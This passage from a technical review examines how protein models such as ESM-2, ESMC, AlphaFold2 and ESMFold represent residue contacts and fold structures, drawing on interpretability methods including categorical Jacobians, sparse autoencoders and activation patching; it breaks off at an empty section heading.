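*SPOT-Contact-LM* supports this with a baseline network trained to predict contacts from the amino-acid sequence alone. Only 6% of the network's L/5 most confident long-range predictions were correct, where L is the number of residues in the protein. Giving the network the attention maps of ESM-1b, ESM-2's predecessor, greatly improved its accuracy.

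Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins, counting two residues as in contact if their Cα atoms were less than 10 Å apart. They used the contact head, a readout that researchers had trained on ESM-2's attention maps and known contacts. Of its L/2 most confident predictions for residues more than 24 places apart along the chain, 87% were correct. Like a distance table, though, a contact map does not determine the protein's handedness.

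Making ESM-2 larger helps up to a point. The 15-billion-parameter version performs about as well as the 3-billion-parameter one, so Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller. Yoo attributes the plateau to the limited number of training sequences. At every size, ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data.

### Changing one residue at a time

The contact head learned from known structures, so some of its accuracy could come from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised a test that uses none, the categorical Jacobian. They change the residue at position i to amino acid a, run ESM-2 again, and record how the scores at all positions shift:

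J(i, a; j, b) = f_jb(x with x_i → a) − f_jb(x)

where f_jb(x) is the score of amino acid b at position j before the softmax. In the toy family, changing K to E at position 1 should lower the score of E at position 4 and raise that of K. A protein of 200 residues takes up to 4,000 runs, one for each position and amino acid, and J has 16 million entries.

For the standard statistical model of a single protein family, a Markov random field, J gives back the couplings exactly. There the score is a baseline plus one coupling W from each other position:

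f_jb(x) = h_jb + Σ_i W_ij(x_i, b)

Changing x_i to a affects one term of the sum, so J = W_ij(a, b) − W_ij(x_i, b). The second part does not depend on a, so subtracting the average over a removes it and leaves the coupling W_ij(a, b) minus its average over a. The same steps on ESM-2 give a 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions, which is then scored in the same way as for the baseline.

A Jacobian is normally a table of derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes. Slightly changing the numbers that encode an amino acid barely affects ESM-2's output. Larger changes gave more accurate contact maps, and replacing the amino acid gave the most accurate ones.

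The categorical Jacobian reached a precision of 0.80 on the 1,431 proteins, compared with 0.67 for the inverse covariance and 0.87 for the contact head. In a protein of 300 residues, that is about 120 correct pairs out of 150, compared with 100 and 130. So most of what the contact head finds is present in ESM-2's amino acid predictions, without any training on structures. However, every protein in the test had more than 1,000 sequences in its alignment, and precision could be much lower for proteins with few relatives.

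The couplings also resemble those of the baseline. The rank correlation between the two sets rises with model size and levels off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

### Stored motifs or a theory of folding

A network that predicts contacts well might approximate the physical forces that fold a chain, or it might store a table of couplings for each protein family and look up the right one. Zhang and colleagues argue for a third explanation, that the network stores smaller tables for pairs of short sequence motifs, which different families can share.

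The dependence on relatives is evidence against the model having learned physics, since forces act on a protein whether or not it has relatives. Further evidence comes from isoforms, variants of a protein that cells can make from one gene by leaving out parts of the sequence. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks the first two helices. ESMFold, whose trunk and structure module turn ESM-2's activations into coordinates, predicts almost the same structure for the rest of the chain as in complete myoglobin. The root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical distance between matching atoms after superposition, is 0.81 Å. The predicted structure has a cleft where the missing helices would be, lined with water-repelling residues that a real protein would normally bury.

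Most of the 18 isoforms in the test showed the same pattern. The chains probably do not fold this way, but Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no experimental evidence of what these isoforms do. AlphaFold2 makes the same error, at 0.49 Å for myoglobin, so using an alignment of related sequences doesn't prevent it.

To separate motifs from whole families, they masked a protein except for two segments of 11 residues that touch, then revealed more residues and watched the contact head. They measured recovery as

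Σ a_ij b_ij / Σ a_ij²

where a_ij and b_ij are the contact probabilities from the full and the masked sequence, and counted a value above 0.5 as success. For segments more than 100 residues apart, half of the pairs recovered once 30 residues on the outer side of each segment were visible. Residues next to the segments were about 2.5 times as effective as the same number at random places. If the network needed to identify the whole family, residues from all over the protein should have done at least as well.

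Recovery was often sudden. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, the predicted contact between helices centred on residues 225 and 421 was absent when 13 neighbouring residues were visible on each side and complete with 14. Among the recovering pairs more than 100 residues apart, recovery jumped by more than 0.5 in 64% when a single residue was added. Such abrupt changes are easier to explain if the network recognises stored patterns than if it calculates physical forces.

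A weaker form of the family hypothesis remains possible. A continuous stretch of visible residues may be enough to identify the family, and ESM-2 sometimes predicted contacts in parts of the sequence that were still masked. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the full fold is not required.

They also estimate how many numbers it would take to store the couplings. A protein of 256 residues has 32,640 residue pairs, with 400 couplings each, so 20,000 families would require 261 billion numbers. If only four contacts per residue matter, each protein has 512 relevant pairs, and the total falls to about 4 billion. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The agreement is intriguing but weak evidence, since networks do not store one coupling per parameter and families that share motifs would need fewer numbers.

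### Features inside ESM-2

These experiments change the input, so they do not show what the activations contain. InterPLM, by Simon and Zou (2024), used SAEs to find thousands of features in smaller versions of ESM-2, including binding sites and structural motifs. Adams and colleagues, in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), did the same with a tool called InterProt. Some of their features follow helices or strands, others mark entire domains, and many respond strongly only in particular protein families. These family-specific features are harder to explain if the network stores only shared motifs.

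Parsan and colleagues applied SAEs to the larger, 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the version that ESMFold uses. Some were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first m features must reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m. This pushes broad properties into the earliest features. Model size mattered more than the type of SAE. Features from the 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 of 476 annotated biological concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for the 8-million-parameter model.

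The contact test used the categorical Jacobian of 50 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' set, computed after replacing the activations of layer 36, the last layer, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Precision stayed close to the unmodified network's. The sparse code therefore preserves the couplings, but the test doesn't identify which features carry them.

Parsan and colleagues also passed the reconstruction to ESMFold for 17 proteins from CASP14, a blind contest in structure prediction. ESMFold's backbones deviated from experiment by 3.1 Å on average, and by 15.1 Å when it received nothing from ESM-2. The deviation was 2.9 Å with layer 36 alone and 3.2 Å with the SAE's version of that layer. However, the structures predicted with and without the SAE differed from each other by 3.1 ± 4.4 Å. If 4.4 is a standard deviation, at least one protein must have changed by about 9 Å or more.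 They had excluded targets on which ESMFold was more than 10 Å off.

Their steering experiment targeted solvent-accessible surface area, the area of a protein that water can reach. They found a feature that tracks how strongly residues repel water and subtracted a multiple of its direction from layer 36's activations while ESM-2 processed myoglobin. The accessible area of the predicted structure grew by 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 Å², with an RMSD of 2.76 Å. The area grew even when ESMFold received the correct amino-acid sequence, so its output depends on ESM-2's activations and not just on the sequence.

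It is less clear that the feature controls exposure. Pushing in the opposite direction should have lowered the area, but left it almost unchanged at first and raised it by 16% at the strongest setting. Myoglobin is already compact, which may explain why it did not shrink further. In a comparison with randomly chosen features, pushes of −0.069, −0.346 and −0.693 raised the area by 128%, 137% and 113%. These increases are far larger than 31.5% and don't grow steadily with the push, though they may come from runs in which steering also changed the sequence. The random features had almost no effect, which supports the result. A simple reading is that steering made the activations resemble those of a different, more water-loving sequence, and ESMFold folded accordingly. The test covers only one protein, and Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary linear probe might have achieved the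 same.

### ESMC and its "world model"

The research institute Biohub has since built a successor to ESM-2 called ESMC, described in the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (Candido, Hayes and colleagues, 2026). Biohub used the same kind of masked training as for ESM-2 but trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, 56 times as many, including many from microbes in soil, the ocean and animal guts. ESMC comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters.

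The main structural measurement is Rao and colleagues' regression on attention maps. According to Yoo, the score is the precision of the L most confident predicted contacts between residues at least 24 places apart. Precision rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on training. According to Biohub's *ESMC*, this computation grows about nineteenfold from the smallest model to the largest. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint, reports an R² of 0.99 for the trend. R² measures how well a straight line fits the models' scores, not how many contacts are right. The trend must eventually level off because precision cannot exceed 1.

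ESMC does much better than ESM-2 per parameter. Biohub reports that the 600-million-parameter ESMC rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 in contact precision on CASP15, the contest after CASP14. This comparison includes contacts between residues as few as six positions apart, so its scores aren't comparable with those for long-range contacts.

Under either view of ESM-2, training on more sequences should improve contact prediction. A larger collection contains more relatives of most proteins, and therefore more co-variation to store. Biohub's scaling tests use protein structures from after a cutoff date, but the language model's training data can still include relatives of those proteins. Scores broken down by the number of relatives would be more informative.

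According to Neurohive, linear classifiers predict function best from layers 50 to 60 of the model's 80, and three-dimensional structure best from the last layers. The sparse autoencoder that Candido and colleagues studied most is at layer 60. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 64 active at each residue and explanations written by AI agents. Because later layers predict structure better, this dictionary may be a better guide to function than to overall shape.

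One of its features does have a clear geometric side: it responds to the nucleophilic elbow, a motif that holds the reactive atom in certain enzymes. Neurohive reports that the feature is active on this motif in 75 of 99 such enzymes, spanning 25 different overall folds. A local arrangement shared by unrelated folds is close to the motifs that Zhang and colleagues propose. However, the count doesn't include the feature's responses to other sites, so a feature that also responded to many of those could reach the same number.

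ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC with the language model's weights held fixed, provides a more demanding test. Without an alignment, it predicts 50 ± 2% of antibody–antigen complexes acceptably well on the FoldBench benchmark, compared with 47 ± 2% for AlphaFold 3 with an alignment. ESMC's activations must therefore contain a lot of information useful for predicting structure. But ESMFold2 also learned from known structures, so its accuracy can't be attributed to ESMC alone.

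Biohub calls this a world model. In its announcement, Biohub hypothesises that training on the sequences of all life makes a network internalise the rules by which proteins fold and interact. The version in Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) is stronger: the models "have learned such a high-fidelity world model of biology". Neurohive calls "world model" a verifiable claim rather than a metaphor.

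ESMC has a world model in the sense that a simple readout of its activations recovers which residues touch. So did ESM-2, with lower precision. Saying that a model has learned the rules of folding is a stronger claim, because those rules should also hold for chains that evolution never selected for stability, such as shortened myoglobin. ESM-2 failed on shortened myoglobin even though it predicted most contacts of ordinary proteins correctly, so ESMC's higher contact precision does not by itself mean that it would do better.

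## AlphaFold2: a network built around pairs of residues

ESM-2 and ESMC keep one vector per residue, so they represent pairs of residues only in their attention weights. AlphaFold2 keeps a vector z_ij for every ordered pair. It learns from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. At CASP14, its backbones had a median error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer* (2021), also from DeepMind, describes the pair representation as containing information about the relative positions of amino acids. The initial pair representation contains almost none of this information.

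### The starting vector

The initial vector depends on little more than two amino acids and their separation along the chain. Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, goes through the computation with a small reimplementation of the network. Leaving aside two extra inputs, templates and recycled outputs, it is

z_ij = A f_i + B f_j + P(i − j)

where f_i is a list of 22 numbers that mainly states the type of amino acid at position i, A and B are learned matrices, and P is a learned vector for each separation. There are 65 such vectors, for separations from −32 to 32, and anything further apart gets the vector for −32 or 32. A leucine at position 10 and a lysine at position 60 therefore start with exactly the same z_ij as a leucine at 200 and a lysine at 500.

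AlphaFold2 uses up to four templates, which are known structures of related proteins. It adds information from their coordinates to the pair representation, so for some proteins the network receives part of the geometry as input. Templates don't seem to matter much, though. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained an open-source version of AlphaFold2 from scratch and found that templates contributed little to accuracy early in training, even with few training structures. They note that the original AlphaFold2 experiments also found a minimal effect, except for proteins with few or no known relatives.

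### How related sequences reach the pair vector

The trunk has 48 blocks of a type that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. Each block updates the pair representation and also an MSA representation, which has a vector m_si for residue i in each aligned sequence s. A step called the outer product mean carries information from the alignment to the pairs. *Inside AlphaFold2*, a technical blog post, gives it as

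z_ij ← z_ij + Linear( (1/N) Σ_s a_si ⊗ b_sj )

where N is the number of sequences, a_si and b_sj are vectors computed from m_si and m_sj, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.

The toy alignment of eight sequences from the discussion of ESM-2 shows what this average can detect. Suppose one entry of a and b is +1 for K and −1 for E. Columns 1 and 4 always hold opposite charges, so the product is −1 in all eight rows and the average is −1. Column 2 alternates between A and S. If A counts as +1 and S as −1, the product with column 1 is +1 in four rows and −1 in the other four, so the average is 0. The pair vector for columns 1 and 4 therefore receives a signal that the one for columns 1 and 2 does not.

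Earlier networks took this step once, but AlphaFold2 repeats it in every block, using an m_si that by then describes more than a single amino acid. The network is also trained to restore entries of the alignment that have been hidden or mutated, much as in ESM-2. Jumper and colleagues included this task so that the network would learn to interpret co-variation without a fixed formula.

Information also flows back from the pairs to the alignment. Within each sequence, residues exchange information by attention, and the score that sets how much residue i takes from residue j includes a weighted sum of the entries of z_ij. If z_ij already indicates that the two residues are close, the network can pass more information between them. The updated alignment then feeds the next outer product mean.

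### Triangle updates

Distances between three residues limit one another. If residues i and k are 5 Å apart and j and k are 6 Å apart, then i and j must be between 1 and 11 Å apart:

|d_ik − d_jk| ≤ d_ij ≤ d_ik + d_jk

A fourth residue l narrows the range. If l is 20 Å from i and 12 Å from j, then d_ij must be at least 8 Å, which leaves 8 to 11 Å. Every other residue in the protein adds a similar limit, and AlphaFold2 has layers that combine evidence from all of them.

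The main one is the triangle multiplicative update:

z_ij ← z_ij + g_ij ⊙ Linear( Norm( Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk ) )

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Norm rescales the sum to a standard range. The vectors a_ik and b_jk are computed from z_ik and z_jk. The gate g_ij, computed from z_ij, has entries between 0 and 1 that control how much of the update gets through. NVIDIA's *triangle_multiplicative_update*, the documentation for a fast version of the layer, lists the same sequence of steps, with normalisation and gating first, then a sum over triangles, then normalisation and gating again. A second version of the update follows the pairs in the opposite direction and sums a_ki ⊙ b_kj instead.

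Products can express limits on distance. Suppose one entry of a_ik is 1 when residues i and k are within 8 Å and 0 otherwise, and the same entry of b_jk does the same for j and k. Their product is 1 only if k is close to both i and j, which means i and j are at most 16 Å apart. Summing over k counts the shared neighbours. If b_jk instead had an entry that is 1 when j and k are more than 20 Å apart and 0 otherwise, the sum would count residues near i but far from j. Even one such residue means that i and j are more than 12 Å apart. These entries are only illustrative, since training determines what a and b contain.

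Triangle attention also brings in the third side. To update z_ij, it takes a weighted average of information from the pairs z_ik, with weights

α_ijk = softmax over k of ( q_ij·r_ik/√c + w·z_jk )

where q_ij and r_ik are vectors of length c computed from z_ij and z_ik. The last term is the contribution of the remaining side, from j to k. A matching layer uses the pairs that end at j instead of those that start at i.

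The two kinds of triangle layer overlap considerably in function. Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that needs less computation. They found that networks with either one alone reach high accuracy, although networks with both are more accurate. *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* introduces Pairmixer, a newer network without triangle attention that matches leading predictors on folding and docking benchmarks and takes 34% less compute to train.

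These layers don't guarantee that the distances agree. Each adds a learned quantity to z_ij, and the result can imply that i and j are 30 Å apart even when both are 5 Å from k. But the layers let the network compare the three sides of the triangle directly, which makes consistency easy to learn, and training penalises errors in the predicted distances and coordinates.

### The distogram head

After the last block, AlphaFold2 converts the pair representation into a distogram with one linear layer and a softmax:

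p_ij = softmax( W(z_ij + z_ji) + b )

These distances are between Cβ atoms, the first carbon of each side chain. Glycine has no Cβ, so its Cα is used instead. The output gives probabilities for 64 distance ranges, the last covering everything beyond about 22 Å. During training, a loss compares these probabilities with the true distances.

Adding z_ij and z_ji makes the prediction the same in both directions, as a distance must be. It also cancels anything that changes sign when the residues swap places. If z_ij contains (5, 2) and z_ji contains (5, −2), the sum is (10, 0), so the distogram cannot depend on the second value. The structure module receives both vectors separately, so it can still use that value, for example to determine which side of residue i has residue j.

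AlphaFold2 gets explicit distance supervision from its distogram loss, although *Inside AlphaFold2* states that the triangle design lets the network learn geometric constraints without such supervision. The layers would allow that if the loss were absent. Because of the loss, a probe of the final pair representation is more informative if it finds something the loss does not reward, such as handedness or the difference between distances of 30 and 60 Å.

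A second linear readout of the final pair representation predicts the size of the errors between pairs of residues. AlphaFold2 uses these predictions to estimate the accuracy of the whole structure.

### From pair vectors to positions

The structure module turns the trunk's output into one frame per residue, a rotation R_i and a position t_i. Its input includes a single representation, which has one vector per residue and comes from the MSA representation's row for the protein itself. The module repeats two steps. It first updates these vectors by exchanging information between residues while the frames stay fixed, then uses each residue's updated vector to move and rotate that residue's frame.

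The exchange uses invariant point attention. Each residue computes a few points in its own frame, and the module places them in common coordinates to compare them with other residues' points. Apart from constant factors, the score for how much residue i takes from residue j is

q_i·r_j + w·z_ij − γ Σ_p |T_i u_ip − T_j v_jp|²

where T_i x means R_i x + t_i, the vectors q_i and r_j come from the single representation, and u_ip and v_jp are the points. The last term makes residues take more from those whose points lie close to their own. Residue j also sends points, which the module converts into the frame of residue i, so that i receives them in terms such as "4 Å ahead of me and 2 Å to the left".

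Rotating or shifting the whole protein does not change the distances between placed points or the relations between frames, so the network does not have to learn separately that a rotated or shifted protein is the same protein.

All frames start out identical, so the distance term at first contains no information about the fold, and the first movements must come from the pair vectors and the single representation. Besides affecting the scores, the pair vectors are part of the information that residues exchange, and Jumper and colleagues call this the primary way the pair representation controls the structure.

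The structure module often breaks the chain during these steps, which lets it adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest. A penalty late in training discourages broken bonds, and any that remain after the prediction are repaired using a physical force field. This repair doesn't improve standard measures of accuracy, so whatever AlphaFold2 gets right about the overall shape is already in the network's prediction.

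### A loss that distinguishes mirror images

The main training loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE):

FAPE = average over k and i of min( c, |T_k⁻¹x_i − T_k*⁻¹x_i*| )

where x_i is a predicted atom position, the asterisks mark the true structure, and c is a cap on the error. The term T_k⁻¹x_i is the position of atom i along the axes of residue k.

In the earlier four-point example, the mirrored point contributes an error of 24 in the frame at point 0 before the error is capped, while a loss on distances would be zero. The supplement to Jumper and colleagues' paper has a section on the chirality of the network and its loss.

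The loss also affects the pair representation, because AlphaFold2 trains the trunk and the structure module together. If a feature of z_ij helps the structure module produce the correct handedness, training can strengthen that feature even though it does not improve the distogram.

### Recycling returns distances to the trunk

AlphaFold2 then runs the whole network again on its own output. The new pass starts from the usual inputs plus the results of the previous pass:

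z_ij ← z_ij + Norm(z_ij^prev) + D(d_ij^prev)

Here z_ij^prev is the final pair vector from the previous pass, d_ij^prev is the distance between the two residues in the predicted structure, and D assigns a learned vector to each range of distances. Jumper and colleagues report that recycling markedly improves accuracy with little extra training time.

The recycled distances come from actual coordinates, so unlike those in the distogram, they always describe a possible shape, even if it is the wrong one. Recycling therefore gives the trunk a consistent set of distances to revise, although the trunk's updates may make them inconsistent again. The distances do not encode handedness, but the recycled pair vectors might.

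Recycling also complicates probing, because from the second pass on, z_ij contains a predicted distance before the first block runs. A successful distance probe at that block would therefore not show anything about what the block computes. Finding where distances first arise requires probing the first pass.

### Structures decoded from every block

To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained trunk and trained a separate structure module on the output of each of its 48 blocks. With four passes through the network, this gives 192 intermediate structures per protein. After the first few blocks, the structures improve in small steps until they stop changing much.

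Videos of four CASP14 proteins show how much the pace varies. A domain is a part of a protein that folds into its own compact unit.

| Protein | Residues | How the decoded structure develops |
|---|---|---|
| LmrP (T1024) | 408 | Both domains fold early, and their packing against each other takes longer |
| Phage RNA polymerase (T1044) | 2,180 | Some domains fold quickly, others take much longer |
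| ORF8 of SARS-CoV-2 (T1064) | 106 | The structure changes several times and needs nearly the full depth of the network |
| T1091 | 863 | Individual domains form early, while their packing keeps changing |

ORF8 is the shortest of the four proteins but takes the longest to settle, with helices and strands rearranging over many blocks, so length is not what makes a protein hard. In LmrP and T1091, the network settles the structure within each domain before it arranges the domains relative to each other, as expected if nearby parts of the structure are easier to determine than distant ones. Four proteins are too few to establish this as a rule, and Jumper and colleagues chose them to cover a range of sizes and difficulties.

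A structure module is also a far more powerful readout than a linear probe. It has its own attention layers and is trained on known structures, so some of the folding may happen in the module rather than the trunk. Training a module on the starting vectors alone would show how much it can do without the trunk.

The difference between the proteins is harder to attribute to the readout. The same 48 modules decode LmrP's domains after a few blocks but ORF8 only near the end, so something in the trunk's activations must take longer to form for ORF8. *Two Stages of Folding* fits linear distance probes to every block of OpenFold, and a linear probe can compute less of the geometry itself.

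AlphaFold2's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs related sequences in its early stages to find roughly the right fold, and can refine it largely without them. They tested this dependence by leaving out two large sequence databases, BFD and MGnify. They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 with GDT, which averages the percentages of Cα atoms that lie within several set distances of their true positions. Removing BFD lowered the score by 0.4 points, removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

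This pattern is consistent with a threshold, since either database can supply enough related sequences for most proteins. But it is only indirect evidence about where in the network the fold appears. A more direct test would withhold the alignment after a certain block and check whether the network still predicts the fold.

### How geometry appears during training

The intermediate structures come from a fully trained network. To study how a network learns to predict structures, Ahdritz and colleagues saved OpenFold's predictions at many points during training. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 of roughly 50,000 hours of processor time.

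The earliest predictions are closer to squashed versions of the right structure than to small or blurred ones. To measure this, Ahdritz and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a structure extends furthest, then the direction of greatest extent at right angles to the first, and then the remaining perpendicular direction. Keeping only the first coordinate projects the structure onto a line, and keeping the first two projects it onto a plane. For example, two residues separated by 12, 4 and 3 Å along the three directions are 13 Å apart in the full structure, about 12.6 Å apart in the plane and 12 Å apart on the line.

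Ahdritz and colleagues compared projections of the predictions at each training step with the prediction at step 5,000 and its projections. If all three dimensions grew together, the errors in one, two and three dimensions should fall at the same time, but if they grew one after another, the one-dimensional error should fall first. The measured curves were closer to the second pattern. For two individual proteins, they also tracked how far the Cα atoms spread along each direction, and found phases that correspond loosely to one, two and three dimensions, so the prediction is nearly flat for a time. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* adds that independent training runs tended to follow a similar progression, beginning with a one-dimensional representation.

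One plausible reason is that the longest direction accounts for most of the error, so getting it right first reduces the loss fastest. The order also means that the predicted structure has no handedness until the third dimension appears, because a flat arrangement of points can be turned over in space to give its mirror image.

The evidence has limits. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the match with flat projections as crude, and their reference is the network's own later prediction, not the experimental structure. Their error measure compares distances, so it cannot distinguish an early prediction from its mirror image. They also measured output coordinates, and a flat output might come either from a flat description in the pair representation or from a structure module that has not yet learned to use the three-dimensional information there.

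Over the same period, accuracy improved earlier for short pieces of the chain than for whole proteins. At step 1,000, fragments of ten residues scored above 50 on GDT-TS, a standard form of GDT, while whole proteins scored below 10. At step 3,000, fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70, and by the end of training the gap had shrunk to ten points.

Correct helices and sheets nevertheless appear late. The score for sheets levelled off hundreds of steps after the score for overall structure. This can happen because GDT-TS accepts roughly correct positions, whereas DSSP, the program that identifies helices and strands, depends on the exact pattern of hydrogen bonds. A ten-residue piece can follow about the right path without forming a helix that DSSP recognises. Helices came first, then sheets, then rarer elements, and most helices went from unrecognised to complete in one jump.

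Some training runs got stuck before any of this happened. Their lDDT-Cα, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 based on distances between nearby Cα atoms, stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for more than 10,000 steps and then suddenly rose above 0.8. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the cap in FAPE was a likely cause. AlphaFold2's procedure applies the cap to all proteins in 90% of training batches. Early in training, most errors exceed the cap, so reducing them slightly doesn't change the loss, and the network learns very little from many batches. Applying the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch instead left some uncapped errors in every batch. All 15 runs with this change learned quickly, compared with two of five without it.

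OpenFold also needs surprisingly few training structures. The full set has about 132,000 protein chains from the PDB, but 10,000 were enough to reach an lDDT-Cα above 0.81, close to the early peak of 0.83 with the full set. With 1,000 chains, the score was 0.64. In another test, Ahdritz and colleagues trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored around 0.7 on a standard set of proteins. When the network trained on helices predicted a protein made of sheets, it got parts of the shape approximately right, but not precisely enough for DSSP to recognise the strands.

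Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns more from local patterns than from whole folds. They add that AlphaFold2 learns how alignments, rather than sequences, relate to structures, and that alignments already contain much of the structural information. This helps explain the result with 1,000 chains. OpenFold has to learn how to extract the co-variation and get from pairs to coordinates, but every input already contains evidence about which residues touch.

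## ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1: changing the fold from inside

AlphaFold2's intermediate structures show when a fold appears, but not which activations cause it. To find the cause, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, copied activations from ESMFold's run on a protein with a hairpin into its run on a protein made of helices. They describe two stages, in which early blocks of the trunk write chemical properties of the residues into the pair representation and later blocks develop distances there. *Two Stages of Folding*, the revised version of the paper, repeats the main experiments in OpenFold and in Boltz-1, one of several models after AlphaFold 3 that predict the joint structure of several molecules (co-folding).

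### How the three trunks differ

In ESMFold, each residue starts with a vector s_i computed from ESM-2's activations. The pair vector z_ij starts as a learned vector that depends only on how far apart i and j are along the chain. Each of the 48 blocks then passes information in both directions. The single-to-pair step computes two shorter vectors, u_i from s_i and v_j from s_j, and adds a linear function of

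[ u_i ⊙ v_j ; u_i − v_j ]

to z_ij. The first half contains the products of matching entries and the second half their differences. Suppose one entry of u and v is +1 for a positively charged residue and −1 for a negatively charged one. The product is then −1 for opposite charges and +1 for equal ones, and the sign of the difference tells which residue of an opposite pair is positive.

The pair vector z_ij in turn influences attention between residues, as in AlphaFold2. Each attention head computes its own weighted sum of the vector's entries, the bias β(z_ij), and adds it to the score that determines how strongly residue i attends to residue j.

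OpenFold copies AlphaFold2's design, in which every block uses an outer product mean to pass information from the multiple sequence alignment (MSA) to the pair representation. Boltz-1 does this in a separate MSA module before its trunk. The trunk, a Pairformer, has no step that passes information from the single representation to the pair representation.

| | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
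| Evolutionary information | ESM-2's activations for one sequence | alignment | alignment |
| Where residue information enters z_ij | every trunk block | every trunk block | MSA module before the trunk |
| What produces coordinates | structure module | structure module | diffusion module, which refines random positions step by step |

Part of the two-stage order therefore follows from the design. ESMFold's pair representation starts with no information about the amino acids, so it has to receive some from the single representation before it can describe a particular fold. The design does not determine how many blocks this transfer takes, or whether the single representation still affects the fold afterwards.

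### Patching hairpins into helices

The donor hairpins come from a pool of about 80,000 in the Protein Data Bank, each with two strands of five to ten residues. The targets have 100 to 400 residues and no strands. For each loop between two helices, Lu and colleagues picked ten donors, lined up the hairpin's loop with the target's, and replaced the target's activations in the surrounding region with the donor's. The revised paper has about 10,000 experiments on 200 targets, up from about 5,000 on 95 in the first version.

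Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks produced a hairpin in about 40% of the experiments. The test for a hairpin is lenient. DSSP has to find two consecutive antiparallel strands with a loop of at most five residues between them, but each strand needs only two residues, so a success can be much shorter than the donor's hairpin.

Patching ESM-2 or the structure module instead of the trunk rarely worked. Replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's before running ESMFold produced hairpins less often than patching the trunk. One possible reason is that the donor's activations come from a run on the whole donor protein, so they can include information about the hairpin's original surroundings that a piece of sequence lacks.

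Lu and colleagues patched one representation at one block at a time to locate the effect, using only the donor–target pairs for which the full patch had worked. Copying the single representation works best at block 0, where it gives a hairpin in about 40% of these pairs, and is effective only up to about block 7. Copying the pair representation does little before block 25 and gives a hairpin in about 20% of these pairs by block 35. The full patch worked in only 40% of experiments, so these rates correspond to about 16% and 8% of all experiments, leaving out any pairs for which only a single-block patch would have worked.

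Between blocks 8 and 25, neither patch works well alone. This is probably because the pair representation already describes the target's residues by then, so it is too late to replace the single representation, but enough blocks remain to undo a change to the pair representation.

How late a pair patch can work depends on which pairs it replaces. The 20% figure applies to patches that replace only pairs with both residues inside the hairpin region. A wider patch, which also replaces pairs with one residue inside and one outside, still works in the last blocks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the narrow patch needs further blocks to make the hairpin's surroundings consistent with it.

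Copying helices into hairpin proteins gives nearly the same timing. A conversion counted as successful if at least half of the region became helical. Success peaks at about 70% at block 0 with the single representation, and at about 33% in blocks 28 to 32 with the pair representation. The two stages are therefore not specific to hairpins, although both experiments concern short pieces of local structure. It is an open question whether contacts between distant parts of a large protein arise in the same way.

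All of these experiments use a single pass through the trunk. The paper's justification is that recycling barely improves the short proteins it considers. But in its own test, this held only for proteins of fewer than 100 residues. Predictions for longer proteins, such as its helical targets, kept changing substantially over several passes. The patched runs therefore produce preliminary predictions. This may not matter much for the mechanism, because Liu and colleagues found that the activations in ESMFold's trunk change very little from one pass to the next.

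### What happens in the first ten blocks

If a hairpin copied into the single representation works only in early blocks, its information must soon move elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tracked this with the interpolation coefficient α, which rises from 0 to 1 as the patched run's pair representation, z_p, moves from the target's, z_t, to the donor's, z_d. It measures progress only along the line from z_t to z_d. If z_t is (0,0), z_d is (4,0) and z_p is (3,5), α is 3/4, even though z_p is further from z_d than z_t is. A high α therefore shows that the patched pair representation has gained something in common with the donor's, but not that the two are close.

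They computed α for 400 successful patches of the single representation at block 0. The pair representation moved towards the donor's almost entirely within the first ten blocks and changed only gradually after that. Switching off the single-to-pair step in blocks 0 to 10 prevented this shift, even though the step worked normally in all later blocks. When they patched the pair representation directly at block 0, α soon fell back towards 0, probably because the unpatched single representation kept writing information about the target's own residues into the pair representation.

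Switching off the step can also prevent hairpins. Lu and colleagues patched the single representation at block 0, then switched off the step for 15 blocks at a time. Hairpins became much rarer when those blocks were within the first 20, but switching off the step in later blocks made little difference.

A linear probe confirms that the single-to-pair step transfers residue identity. At the first block, the probe predicts the amino acid at position i from z_ij barely better than chance. Its accuracy rises through blocks 0 to 15, but not when the single-to-pair step is turned off. After patching the donor's single representation into the target at block 0, the probe predicts the donor's amino acids from the target's pair vectors.

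Lu and colleagues also compared the size of the updates across blocks. The single-to-pair step contributes most in blocks 0 to 10, and the pair vectors' influence on attention grows in blocks 30 to 40. Because they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, the curves show where each path is strongest but can't be used to compare the two paths' strengths. Liu and colleagues made a rough comparison using an attribution method. They traced about a third of the pair features' activity to the single representation, but only about 6% of the single features' activity to the pair representation.

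### Steering charge

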